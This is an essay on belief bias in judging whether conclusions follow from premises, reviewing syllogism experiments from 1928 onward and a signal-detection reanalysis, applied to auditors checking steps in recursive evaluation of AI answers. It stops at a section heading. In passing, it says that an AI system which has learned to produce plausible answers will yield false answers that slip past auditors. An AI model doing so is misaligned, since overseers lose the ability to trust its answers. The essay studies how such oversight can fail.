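# Belief Bias and the Judgment of Whether a Conclusion Follows

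## The task of judging only whether an answer follows

Belief bias is the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect a judgment that should concern only whether the conclusion follows from its premises. People tend to accept bad arguments for things they believe and to reject good arguments for things they do not. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1920s, mostly by giving students syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises relate three categories and a conclusion joins two of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* gives a typical example: every psychological scientist does empirical research, and William James did empirical research, so James was a psychological scientist. Because the conclusion is true, it is easy to miss that it does not follow from the premises, which leave open that James was some other kind of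 empirical researcher, such as a chemist.

Belief bias bears on recursive evaluation, a proposed way of overseeing AI systems when they answer questions too large for any one person to check from beginning to end. Someone splits such a question into sub-questions and keeps splitting until each remaining question is small enough to check directly. This produces a tree in which each node holds a question and its answer. The answers directly beneath a node are its child answers, and the inference from them to the node's own answer is a step. An auditor, who may be a person or another model, judges one step at a time.

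Take the question of whether drug D can disturb the heart's rhythm. One sub-question is which group of drugs D belongs to, and another is what the drugs in that group do to the QT interval, the part of an electrocardiogram that covers the discharge and recovery of the heart's main pumping chambers. A long QT interval raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Suppose the child answers are "D is in group X" and "all drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval", and the node's answer is that D lengthens it. The auditor of this node takes the child answers as true and judges only whether the node's answer follows from them. The auditor does not look up D or group X, because other auditors check those answers further down.

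Ought, a research organisation, tried a small version of the scheme with film reviews. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, and built a tree of subclaims and quotations to support it. A second expert picked quotations to undermine each step. Judges then saw a step without the rest of its tree. For the top step, the question began "Assuming all of the subclaims are true", and they gave the probability that the root claim was true. Ought counted a claim as true only if the judges rated every step in its tree as likely valid.

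This weakest-link rule holds because if the answers at the bottom of a tree are true and every step is valid, the answer at the top must be true. So if the top answer is false, some answer at the bottom is false or some step is invalid, and auditors can search for either error without anyone having to understand the whole tree.

### Valid, true, sound and plausible

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion, and an invalid argument can contain only true statements, like the one about William James. Truth belongs to single statements and depends on how the world is. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. A conclusion is plausible, or believable, if it fits what the person judging it already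 thinks about the world, apart from the argument for it. Plausibility therefore varies from person to person. A cardiologist may find a statement about the QT interval obvious, while a tax lawyer has no view of it.

Suppose the child answers in the drug example are instead "all drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval" and "drug D lengthens the QT interval", and the answer is "D is in group X". A pharmacologist may find this answer plausible, and it may even be true, but it doesn't follow from the child answers. Some antibiotics lengthen the QT interval, so if group X is a family of drugs for irregular heartbeat and D is an antibiotic, both child answers can be true while the answer is false. One such case is enough to show that the inference is invalid. Logicians call this fault an undistributed middle. As Wallace explained in *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence* (1970),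 the premises make no claim about the whole of the class that has to connect the other two, which here is the class of drugs that lengthen the QT interval. Similarly, all horses and all pigs are animals, but no pig is a horse. Few people would conclude that pigs are horses, because the conclusion is absurd. But many people accept an argument of the same form from *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018): flowers have petals, roses have petals, therefore roses are flowers.

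In the opposite case, the child answers are "all drugs in group X are safe in pregnancy" and "thalidomide is in group X", and the answer is "thalidomide is safe in pregnancy". Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, so an auditor with any medical knowledge will know that the answer is false. But the step is valid, because if both child answers were true, the answer would have to be true. The auditor of this step should therefore pass it. The error is in a child answer, and whoever audits that child should catch it.

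An auditor who passes a step toward a dangerous answer does not thereby endorse the answer. Under a weakest-link rule, the tree still fails once another auditor rejects the false child answer. If the auditor of the upper step rejects a good inference, the failure is attributed to the wrong step. The false statement that "all drugs in group X are safe in pregnancy" may then remain in use and support answers about other drugs in the group, whose effects are less well known than thalidomide's.

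Most steps in a real tree are looser than either example. If two good trials find that patients on drug D have longer QT intervals, the answer "D lengthens the QT interval" is well supported, meaning that the child answers, if true, make it likely enough to rely on. It is not strictly valid, because both trials could have given misleading results. Ought's trees consisted largely of such steps, and in one tree the judges missed a gap. The root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading in spite of the ban. The judges overlooked that these subclaims did not show the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and in fact the reviewer cared about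 the film's artistic treatment of history.

With steps of this kind, it is harder to separate judging the link from judging the answer. A judge asked how likely a claim is, assuming the subclaims, can correctly give a high probability to a claim that was nearly certain beforehand, even if the subclaims add nothing. Strictly valid and invalid arguments are useful in experiments because, with them, a conclusion's prior likelihood cannot justify judging that it follows.

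### Where validity and believability conflict

Validity and believability can combine in four ways. The table gives a drug example of each, the verdict an auditor should reach, and the direction in which belief bias would push the auditor.

| Combination | Example | Correct verdict | Effect of belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | All drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval; D is in group X; so D lengthens it | Pass | Pushes towards the correct verdict |
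| Valid, unbelievable | All drugs in group X are safe in pregnancy; thalidomide is in group X; so thalidomide is safe in pregnancy | Pass | Wrongful rejection |
| Invalid, believable | All drugs in group X lengthen the QT interval; D lengthens it; so D is in group X | Reject | Wrongful pass |
| Invalid, unbelievable | All drugs that are safe in pregnancy are in group Y; thalidomide is in group Y; so thalidomide is safe in pregnancy | Reject | Pushes towards the correct verdict |

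Valid but unbelievable arguments and invalid but believable ones are conflict items, and only they can reveal the bias. On all other items, an auditor who never reads the child answers and passes whatever sounds right will judge every step correctly. If 90 of the 100 steps in a tree are free of conflict, that auditor scores 90 per cent.

A wrongful pass is the more obvious danger to oversight, since it lets through a false answer that sounds right, and an AI system that has learned to produce plausible answers will produce many of these. Wrongful rejection is also harmful, because answers that are both surprising and correct are among the most valuable a capable system could produce, and a biased auditor will reject them however good the argument.

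The auditor should also set aside the truth of the answer because a step check is useful only if it adds something to what people already think. Suppose an auditor passes 90 per cent of valid steps and 30 per cent of invalid ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds that the step is valid by 90/30, or three. Now suppose the auditor passes 90 per cent of steps with plausible answers, whether or not the inference is valid. For someone who already knows that the answer is plausible, a pass multiplies the odds by 90/90, which leaves them unchanged. Treating twenty such passes in one tree as independent checks would count the same prior opinions twenty times. Recursive evaluation exists for questions on which those opinions are not reliable enough.

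Ought ruled this out in its own experiment by showing some judges only the root claims, with no argument. Their median credence was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when forced to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The judges had no useful beliefs about the reviews, so any success with the trees had to come from the arguments. By contrast, a specialist auditing a step in their own field has strong and mostly accurate beliefs about many of the answers.

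### The studies before 1983

In 1928 Wilkins published the earliest study in English of errors in syllogisms. She gave students four versions of a reasoning test, similar in logical form, in which the terms were familiar words, letters, strange technical-sounding words, or "suggestive" material. In most of the suggestive items, the conclusion was either true but did not follow or false but did follow. For example, the premises that all Anglo-Saxons are English and all British are Anglo-Saxons lead validly to the false conclusion that all British are English. Students did better with familiar material than with suggestive material. General ability gave only partial protection against errors. Wallace reports that scores on the test correlated at about 0.50 with a college entrance examination, and that one student who ranked third on the examination came behind 39 of the 69 students on syllogisms.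 But Parrott (1967), in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, found serious flaws in the comparison. Wilkins had chosen the suggestive items by her own judgment, the versions did not match exactly in logical structure, and she did little statistical analysis of the differences.

A smaller study came closer to isolating belief. Janis and Frick (1943), in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*, gave 19 people a reasoning test and afterwards asked them whether they agreed with each conclusion. Participants made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and the reverse when they disagreed. A general readiness to say "valid" cannot explain this pattern, because it would produce extra errors on invalid arguments in both cases. Wallace considered the study the soundest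 of the early ones because it used genuine syllogisms and measured what participants believed. But the sample was very small, and accepting an argument may have made participants more likely to agree with its conclusion afterwards.

Morgan and Morton (1944) compared emotionally charged arguments with the same forms in letters and concluded that personal convictions distort reasoning, though they had not measured anyone's convictions. Wallace, building on a critique by Henle and Michael (1956), objected that the charged arguments were wordier, that Wilkins had already found letters harder than familiar words, and that expressions such as "most", "usually" and "may be" invited students to estimate how likely the conclusion was. Lefford (1946) avoided some of these faults and found that 74 per cent of students scored below 10 out of 100 on emotional syllogisms, against fewer than 10 per cent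 on neutral ones. Wallace judged that the truth of the conclusion favoured the correct verdict in 13 of the 20 neutral items and the wrong verdict in none. Among the 20 emotional items, it favoured the wrong verdict in 11 and the correct one in four. He was guessing what American students believed in 1941, though two American women who did not know his hypothesis broadly agreed with his classification. If he was right, Lefford's result is rather good evidence of belief bias but poor evidence about emotion.

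Other critics doubted that belief had any effect. Henle and Michael found that fuller instructions made people more accurate on both charged and symbolic material, and Henle (1962) argued that many apparent errors of logic come from people who have not accepted the logical task or have restated the premises to themselves. Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) developed the point about premises in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*. People often take "all A are B" to mean that all B are A as well. An auditor who read the QT example that way would think that every drug that lengthens the interval is in group X, and would then be reasoning correctly from a misread child answer. Wilkins had found 26 per cent of her students willing to reverse a statement about good students and high test grades, although Wallace noted that the reversed statement was itself plausible.

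To remove this complication, Revlin and colleagues gave 25 students problems in which reversing the premises could not change the correct answer. On valid problems, the students chose correctly 83 per cent of the time when logic agreed with belief and about 67 per cent when it conflicted. Fewer than half of the errors on the valid conflict problems were choices of the believed conclusion, and Revlin and colleagues called the effect of belief modest. Barston (1986) recounts in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning* that, by then, some theorists held that belief bias was weak compared with the effect of logic and arose from misread premises or a failure to accept the logical task. These explanations matter for an audit because they call for different repairs. Careful wording of the child answers could prevent misreading, and better instructions might correct a misunderstanding of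 the task, but neither would help much if belief itself changes the verdict.

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) also questioned the modest effect. They pointed out that one of the conflict problems contained hardly any conflict. Its premises were that no U.S. governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheiks do. The correct choice was "Some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors", which is also true, so students did not have to override a belief to choose it. Most of the problems were also valid, and earlier work suggested that belief has more influence on invalid ones. Evans and colleagues therefore asked students about one conclusion at a time, kept the control on reversed premises, and found a much larger effect.

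## The 1983 experiments that set logic against belief

To vary validity and believability independently while keeping the wording almost the same, Evans and colleagues swapped two terms. Most people believe that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but few believe that some cigarettes are not addictive. The premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" support only the conclusion that few believe. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones cannot be addictive. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because both premises could be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises makes the believable conclusion the valid one.

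Evans and colleagues built three more sets of problems the same way, about police dogs and highly trained dogs, vitamin tablets and nutritional things, and millionaires and rich people. They had 32 other people rate the conclusions from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). "Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" averaged 6.44, and the reversed statement averaged 2.75. Across the four topics, believable conclusions averaged about 6.1 and unbelievable ones about 3.1.

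Each pair of premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. The one on police dogs mentions guard dogs, guide dogs and public concern about accidents, and states that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. Students had to say whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. It does not, because every highly trained dog might be a police dog. The instructions were to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion "necessarily follows from the statements in the passage". An auditor who takes the child answers as given has almost the same task.

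The wording also controlled for two other sources of error. The first was reversing a premise, which did no harm because statements with "no" and "some" keep their meaning when reversed. The second was atmosphere, a tendency to accept conclusions that resemble the premises in wording. One premise with "no" and one with "some" incline people to accept a conclusion with "some … are not". Every conclusion in the 1983 experiments had that form, so atmosphere favoured all four kinds of argument equally.

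### Acceptance rates

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each judged four passages, one of every kind. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion in this experiment and the next two.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Correct on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
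| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 27 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 | 48 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 | 43 |

In Experiment 1, the students accepted 92 per cent of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. On conflict items, where logic and belief favoured different answers, they were right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Revlin and colleagues had reported about 67 per cent correct.

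The news-style passages might have drawn attention away from the premises, and having to explain each answer might have changed the answers. Experiment 2 therefore had four groups. One repeated the original procedure, one saw the bare premises, one thought aloud while working and one gave no explanations. All four showed the same pattern. Half of each group also saw conclusions with the terms in the opposite order, because earlier research suggested that the layout of the premises makes one order feel more natural. The order of the terms made no significant difference either.

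In Experiment 3, Evans and colleagues tested a cue that could have made the students look more logical than they were. In the earlier problems, "some" came before the same term in the premise and the conclusion whenever the argument was valid, and never when it was invalid. Rearranging half the premises to remove this cue hardly changed acceptance rates. Evans and colleagues also rewrote the instructions to tell students to decide whether the conclusion followed from the information given, "and this information only", and to answer "yes" if, and only if, it did, a rule repeated at the end. Accuracy on conflict items was still 43 per cent. Evans and colleagues thought that if students were still failing to accept the logical task, as Henle had suggested, it was because they were unable to.

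In all three experiments, belief affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. The gap in acceptance rates between believable and unbelievable conclusions was 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and 46 for valid ones in Experiment 1, 53 and 24 in Experiment 2, and 61 and 38 in Experiment 3. Psychologists call this the belief-by-logic interaction, and most theories of belief bias since 1983 have tried to explain it. The interaction fell just short of statistical significance in Experiment 3, and critics later questioned whether differences between raw percentages can establish it.

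The same figures show that the students' acceptance of a conclusion was good evidence that the argument was valid when they found the conclusion unbelievable, but poor evidence when they found it believable. In Experiment 3, a "yes" to an unbelievable conclusion multiplied the odds that the argument was valid by 53/6, or nearly nine, while a "yes" to a believable conclusion multiplied them by 91/67, or about 1.4.

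A reviewer of the 1983 paper objected that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have something wrong with its premises, and that odd premises might upset people's reasoning. The premise "No addictive things are inexpensive" is indeed odd. But in Experiment 1, students accepted 92 per cent of the believable conclusions that did not follow and 46 per cent of the unbelievable ones that did. Both kinds of conclusion came from the same premises, so odd premises alone cannot explain the difference.

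### What the students said about their answers

Evans and colleagues recorded the explanations and scored whether the student mentioned both premises and whether they brought in irrelevant information, from the rest of the passage or from general knowledge. Students who accepted a conclusion differed most from those who rejected it when the argument was valid but the conclusion unbelievable. Of the students who accepted these conclusions, 68 per cent cited both premises and 26 per cent cited something irrelevant. Among those who rejected them, the figures were 19 and 63 per cent.

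A student may reach a verdict first and then look for reasons to defend it, so this may not show two ways of thinking, one careful and one careless. Someone who has accepted an unbelievable conclusion can cite only the premises, while someone who has rejected it can mention the dangers of smoking. In 1975 Wason and Evans had found, with a different reasoning task, that people gave logical-sounding reasons for answers that a simple bias appeared to have produced, and showed no insight into where those answers came from.

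Evans and colleagues concluded that the reports were partly genuine and partly rationalization. Six students in Experiment 2 accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, against both logic and belief. All six cited both premises and nothing irrelevant, as one would expect if they had ignored their beliefs and made a mistake in reasoning from the premises. Students' answers also varied with the order in which they mentioned things while thinking aloud. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who talked only about the conclusion followed belief 70 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who went from the conclusion to the premises and 30 per cent for those who started from the premises. But students who never mentioned the premises brought up irrelevant information more often when logic contradicted their answer, as if they had more to explain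 away.

Starting from the premises gave students much less protection against invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Those who did so still followed belief 54 per cent of the time, and only about a quarter of all the spoken reports had this order. Mentioning the premises hardly helped either. Across the three experiments, students who mentioned both accepted 70 per cent of these arguments, and the rest accepted 77 per cent. An auditor who passes a plausible step and quotes both child answers in support may therefore have been no more critical than one who quotes neither.

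It is unclear whether reading the premises first would change people's judgments. People who start with the premises tend to reason better, but this is only a correlation. In *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley steered people's attention towards the premises or the conclusion, and the influence of belief stayed the same.

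Experiment 3 also gave each student two valid but unbelievable problems, equivalent in logic but with different topics and the premises arranged differently. Nine of the 16 students who accepted one version also accepted the other, as did eight of the 16 who rejected it, so a student's answer to one problem barely predicted the answer to the other. Evans and colleagues took this as evidence of a conflict within each person that can go either way on a given occasion, rather than a division between logical and illogical people. With only 32 students and one pair of problems each, the result cannot rule out moderate differences in ability, and later studies did find that people of higher general intelligence resist the bias better. Still, one correct verdict on a conflict item is weak evidence that an auditor is reliable.

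### Checking only what seems false

Part of the interaction might have come from the materials. The believable conclusions were rated near the top of the scale, while the unbelievable ones were only about a point below the midpoint, so belief may have swayed people more towards accepting the believable conclusions than towards rejecting the unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues raised this possibility and could not exclude it. The interaction still appeared in later experiments that used conclusions that are false by definition, such as "Some kings are not men", so the materials are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

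The simplest explanation of the process is selective scrutiny. A person first asks whether the conclusion is believable, accepts it without reasoning if it is, and works out whether it follows from the premises if it is not. An auditor who worked this way would pass the plausible answer "D is in group X" without checking it against the child answers, but would carefully examine the step about thalidomide. Similarly, Lord, Lepper and Ross found in 1979 that people took studies at face value when the results agreed with their views and criticised the methods when they did not.

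Experiment 1 fits this account because validity made no difference to how often students accepted believable conclusions. The later experiments fit it less well. In those, students accepted believable conclusions 20 to 24 percentage points more often when they followed from the premises, so at least some students were checking them. The thinking-aloud reports also gave selective scrutiny little support. On this account, people should go back to the premises more often when a conclusion is unbelievable, but they went from conclusion to premises in 31 per cent of reports for unbelievable conclusions and 27 per cent for believable ones. Barston nevertheless came to favour selective scrutiny after finding that extended instruction on the meaning of logical necessity did not remove the interaction. That finding is mainly evidence against the rival view that people misunderstand what they have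 to judge.

### Mistaking "possible" for "necessary"

Premises can force a conclusion, rule it out or leave it open. According to the misinterpreted necessity account, people handle the first two cases correctly but go wrong in the third. Brand, Riesterer and Ragni (2021) present this account as a flow chart in *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning*. In the chart, a person accepts a conclusion that the premises force and rejects one that they rule out. If the premises leave it open, the person accepts it if it is believable and rejects it if it is not.

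All the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were open, meaning that the premises neither established them nor ruled them out. The premises about cheap cigarettes do not contradict the statement that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so a student who thinks a conclusion need only be compatible with the premises will see no reason to reject it. An auditor with this misunderstanding might read both child answers closely and still pass "D is in group X" because they do not exclude it.

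If this account is right, the interaction should disappear when the premises either establish or contradict every conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) tested such arguments in two experiments in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, and the interaction did disappear. This result strongly supports the account and suggests that a plausible answer is most dangerous when the child answers neither establish nor contradict it.

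Misinterpreted necessity explains responses to valid arguments less well. Someone who accepts whatever the premises force should accept a valid conclusion even if it is absurd, but the students in 1983 accepted valid conclusions 24 to 46 percentage points less often when they were unbelievable. In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper (2001) asked people whether conclusions were possible given the premises. People can't fail this task by confusing "possible" with "necessary", because possibility is the correct standard. They still rejected unbelievable conclusions more often than neutral ones, on every kind of syllogism. *Debiasing by instruction*, which tried to replicate one of Newstead and colleagues' results, found that clearer instructions did not reliably remove the bias either.

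A related account attributes belief bias to uncertainty rather than to a misunderstanding of what it means for a conclusion to follow. Quayle and Ball (2000), in *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, proposed that people fall back on belief when an argument demands more than their working memory can hold. Their earlier paper, *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning* (1997), reported that people were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

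### A search that stops early or looks one way

Other theorists think that people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true, which they call a mental model. For the cigarette premises, someone might imagine a few cheap cigarettes that are not addictive and a few expensive addictive things that are not cigarettes. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true in this model. To discover that it does not follow from the premises, the person has to imagine another model in which all the addictive things are expensive cigarettes.

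According to the mental-models account of belief bias, which Oakhill and Johnson-Laird put forward in 1985, a person who finds the conclusion believable stops after the first model, while a person who finds it unbelievable keeps looking for a model that refutes it. No such model exists if the argument is valid, so the extra search can only help to expose an invalid one. This would explain why belief matters more for invalid arguments. The account also predicts that this interaction between belief and validity would disappear in Newstead and colleagues' first two experiments, as it did, so they ran three more to separate the account from misinterpreted necessity. The results favoured mental models. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people do not build alternative models once a believable conclusion fits their first one.

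Valid but unbelievable arguments are also a problem for the mental-model account, because people who search for a refutation and find none should accept the conclusion. Belief also affects problems that allow only one model, where there is no further search to cut short. Mental-model theorists therefore added other ways for belief to affect reasoning. *Can any ostrich fly?* describes three ways in the theory: belief can change how people interpret the premises, cut short their search, or filter a conclusion after they have reached it. With these additions, the account fits more of the results but is harder to refute.

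Selective processing, a later account, gives belief two roles from the start. By default, people accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. If they go on to reason, they build only one model, trying to support a believable conclusion or refute an unbelievable one. An invalid argument of the open kind has both supporting and refuting models, so people tend to find whichever they look for. A valid argument has only supporting models, so the attempt to refute it fails and people are more likely to judge it correctly. The default response explains why people still accept valid conclusions somewhat less often when they are unbelievable.

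On both accounts, the auditor checks a plausible step in good faith but in the wrong way. The auditor imagines a drug in group X that lengthens the QT interval, sees that this agrees with everything in the child answers, and never considers an antibiotic outside the group. When the answer is that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy, the auditor looks hard for a flaw in the inference. The auditor would therefore be more likely to catch a bad step when it leads to a surprising answer than when it leads to an expected one.

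### Evidence from reading times

Acceptance rates alone cannot settle which account is right. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, analysed 22 studies and found the data structurally too sparse to distinguish the accounts. Researchers have therefore also measured where people look and for how long. If disbelief triggers a search for refuting models, as in the mental-models account, people should spend more time on the premises after reading an unbelievable conclusion. Ball and Quayle (1999), in *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tracked the eyes of 20 students, with usable recordings from 17, and found no such effect, though a null result from 17 people is weak evidence against that account. On invalid problems, the students looked at the premises for longer after seeing the conclusion than before, which fits the uncertainty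 account better. Ball and Quayle also suspected that people thinking aloud fall silent when a problem becomes difficult, so the distinct strategies reported in 1983 might partly reflect the method.

A second eye-movement study, *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning* (Ball, Phillips and colleagues, 2006), favoured selective processing over both a biased search for refutations and a response based on uncertainty. But the premises were arranged differently in its valid and invalid problems, which might have caused the differences in reading time. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, removed this confound. They gave 48 undergraduates 16 problems on a computer, with the premises and conclusion hidden until the student clicked on them, and recorded how long each statement stayed in view.

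Selective scrutiny predicts that people will spend more time on the premises when the conclusion is unbelievable. Stupple and Ball found no overall effect of belief on premise times, though they warned against relying on a null result. Students did spend longer on the premises when logic and belief conflicted, so they did not simply accept believable but invalid arguments without checking them. They spent longer on valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable and on invalid arguments when it was believable, although the second difference was not reliable on its own.

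Half of Stupple and Ball's problems had a premise layout that people find harder. With the easier layout, students accepted 76 per cent of valid believable conclusions and 72 per cent of valid unbelievable ones, so belief hardly affected their judgments of valid arguments. With the harder layout, the figures were 88 and 60. Selective scrutiny predicts more random errors on hard problems but no greater influence of belief, so this result also counts against it. The results suggest that auditors may wrongly reject surprising answers more often as steps become harder to follow. They also suggest that auditors may wrongly pass plausible answers even on easier steps, since students accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions in the easier layout.

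Stupple and Ball thought their results best fitted a parallel-process model, in which people assess logic and believability at the same time and take longer when the two disagree. But three years later, in *When logic and belief collide* (2011), Stupple, Ball and colleagues interpreted another set of reasoning times as support for selective processing. The timing evidence has weakened the idea that people do no checking at all, but it hasn't decided between the accounts in which they check badly. *Eye movements pupil dilation and conflict detection in reasoning* adds that conflict between logic and belief affects how long people take, how their gaze shifts and how far their pupils widen, even when they give the answer that belief favours.

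## Whether belief weakens judgment or moves the threshold

The accounts described so far disagree about how people check an argument, but as Trippas and colleagues point out, nearly all of them predict that people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. The main support for this prediction is the belief-by-logic interaction reported in 1983. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that psychologists had misread the interaction ever since. In their view, people judge the logic equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but need a less convincing argument to accept a conclusion they believe.

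Examiners can make the same two errors. One examiner can't tell good scripts from bad ones, while another ranks the scripts well but sets the pass mark too low for some candidates. Someone else can correct the second error later by changing the pass mark, but not the first, because the first examiner's marks don't show which scripts are better.

### Discriminability and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates the two kinds of error. OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces the theory to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on sensation. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will occasionally judge the lighter one to be heavier. According to the theory, this happens because the same weight feels slightly different each time, and on those occasions the lighter one felt heavier, so the person was not guessing.

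Dube and colleagues applied this idea to arguments. They used "argument strength" for the judge's impression of how well an argument's premises support its conclusion. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. A graph of the impressions shows two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for valid arguments further to the right. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same width, and their standard deviation is the unit of measurement. The distance between their centres is the judge's discriminability, or d′. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

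The judge also needs a criterion, which is how strong an argument must be for the judge to call it valid. Raising the criterion leads the judge to accept fewer invalid arguments but also to reject more valid ones.

Nobody can observe the curves or the criterion directly, but researchers can estimate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of valid arguments that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of invalid arguments that the judge accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are:

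d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

These formulas follow from placing the centre of the invalid curve at 0, the centre of the valid curve at d′ and the criterion at t. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t, so z(H) − z(F) = d′. Half their sum, with the sign reversed, is t − d′/2, which is how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between the curves. So c is 0 for a judge who favours neither answer, negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

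The percentage of correct answers combines the two quantities. OECS gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new ones. The first person gets 84 per cent of the answers right and the second only 74 per cent, yet d′ is about 2 for both. The second person's memory is about as good, but they say "old" much more readily.

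### An interaction without any change in ability

The table describes a hypothetical auditor whose d′ is 1 for every kind of step. It shows what the auditor would accept at five positions of the criterion, measured from the centre of the curve for invalid steps.

| Criterion | c | Valid steps accepted (%) | Invalid steps accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 93 | 69 | 24 |
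| 0 | −0.5 | 84 | 50 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69 | 31 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 31 | 7 | 24 |

The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. Here the curve rises steeply from the lower left and flattens towards the upper right. Changing the criterion moves the auditor along this curve, whereas a better auditor would have a different curve, closer to the upper left corner.

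If the auditor sets the criterion at −0.5 for believable answers and at 1 for unbelievable ones, the auditor accepts 93 per cent of valid and 69 per cent of invalid steps with believable answers, but only 50 per cent of valid and 16 per cent of invalid steps with unbelievable answers. Believability raises acceptance by 53 percentage points for invalid steps and by 43 for valid ones. Evans and colleagues reported this kind of interaction in 1983, and it appears here even though the auditor's ability to tell valid steps from invalid ones stays the same.

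Comparing raw differences in this way is safe only if the ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1. If the ROC is curved, a change in the criterion can look like a change in ability. Testing more people only makes the spurious interaction more likely to be statistically significant.

Dube and colleagues produced the same pattern in real people, using arguments that contained nothing to believe or disbelieve. They told one group that 85 per cent of the conclusions were valid and another that 15 per cent were, although the true figure was 50 per cent for both. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, scored the first group's answers as if they were judgments of believable conclusions and the second group's as if they were judgments of unbelievable ones. Accuracy was then 74 per cent on the items without "conflict" and 44 per cent on the "conflict" items.

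Rotello and Heit also showed algebraically that this gap is unavoidable. If a test contains equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the difference in accuracy between non-conflict and conflict items always equals the difference in overall acceptance between believable and unbelievable conclusions. The low scores on conflict items in 1983 therefore establish that belief changed the students' verdicts, but not that it damaged their reasoning.

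### Recalculating the 1983 results

Applying the formulas to the acceptance rates from the second 1983 experiment gives these values:

| Conclusion | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1.080 | 0.412 | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| Unbelievable | 0.305 | −1.126 | 1.43 | 0.41 |

The criterion moved by more than a standard deviation, as Dube and colleagues would expect. But d′ was also less than half as large for believable conclusions as for unbelievable ones, so a curved ROC does not explain the whole interaction in these data.

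The difference of 0.76 in d′ is imprecise, however. Each proportion comes from only 64 answers, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. Each student also gave only one answer of each kind, which is too few to calculate d′ for individuals. The values in the table therefore come from pooled answers, and pooling distorts them.

Trippas and colleagues illustrate the distortion with two people who both have a d′ of 1. One has a strict criterion and accepts 31 per cent of valid and 7 per cent of invalid arguments, while the other has a lenient criterion and accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Averaging their answers gives 57 and 28 per cent, which corresponds to a d′ of only 0.76. If the students in 1983 varied more in their criteria for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling would lower d′ for the believable conclusions even if no student reasoned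 any worse. To explain the entire difference, the criteria would need a large standard deviation of nearly 2, but part of the difference could be due to chance. Pooling can also hide a real difference, so one small pooled data set cannot show whether belief weakens judgment or moves the threshold.

### Two models of the same judgments

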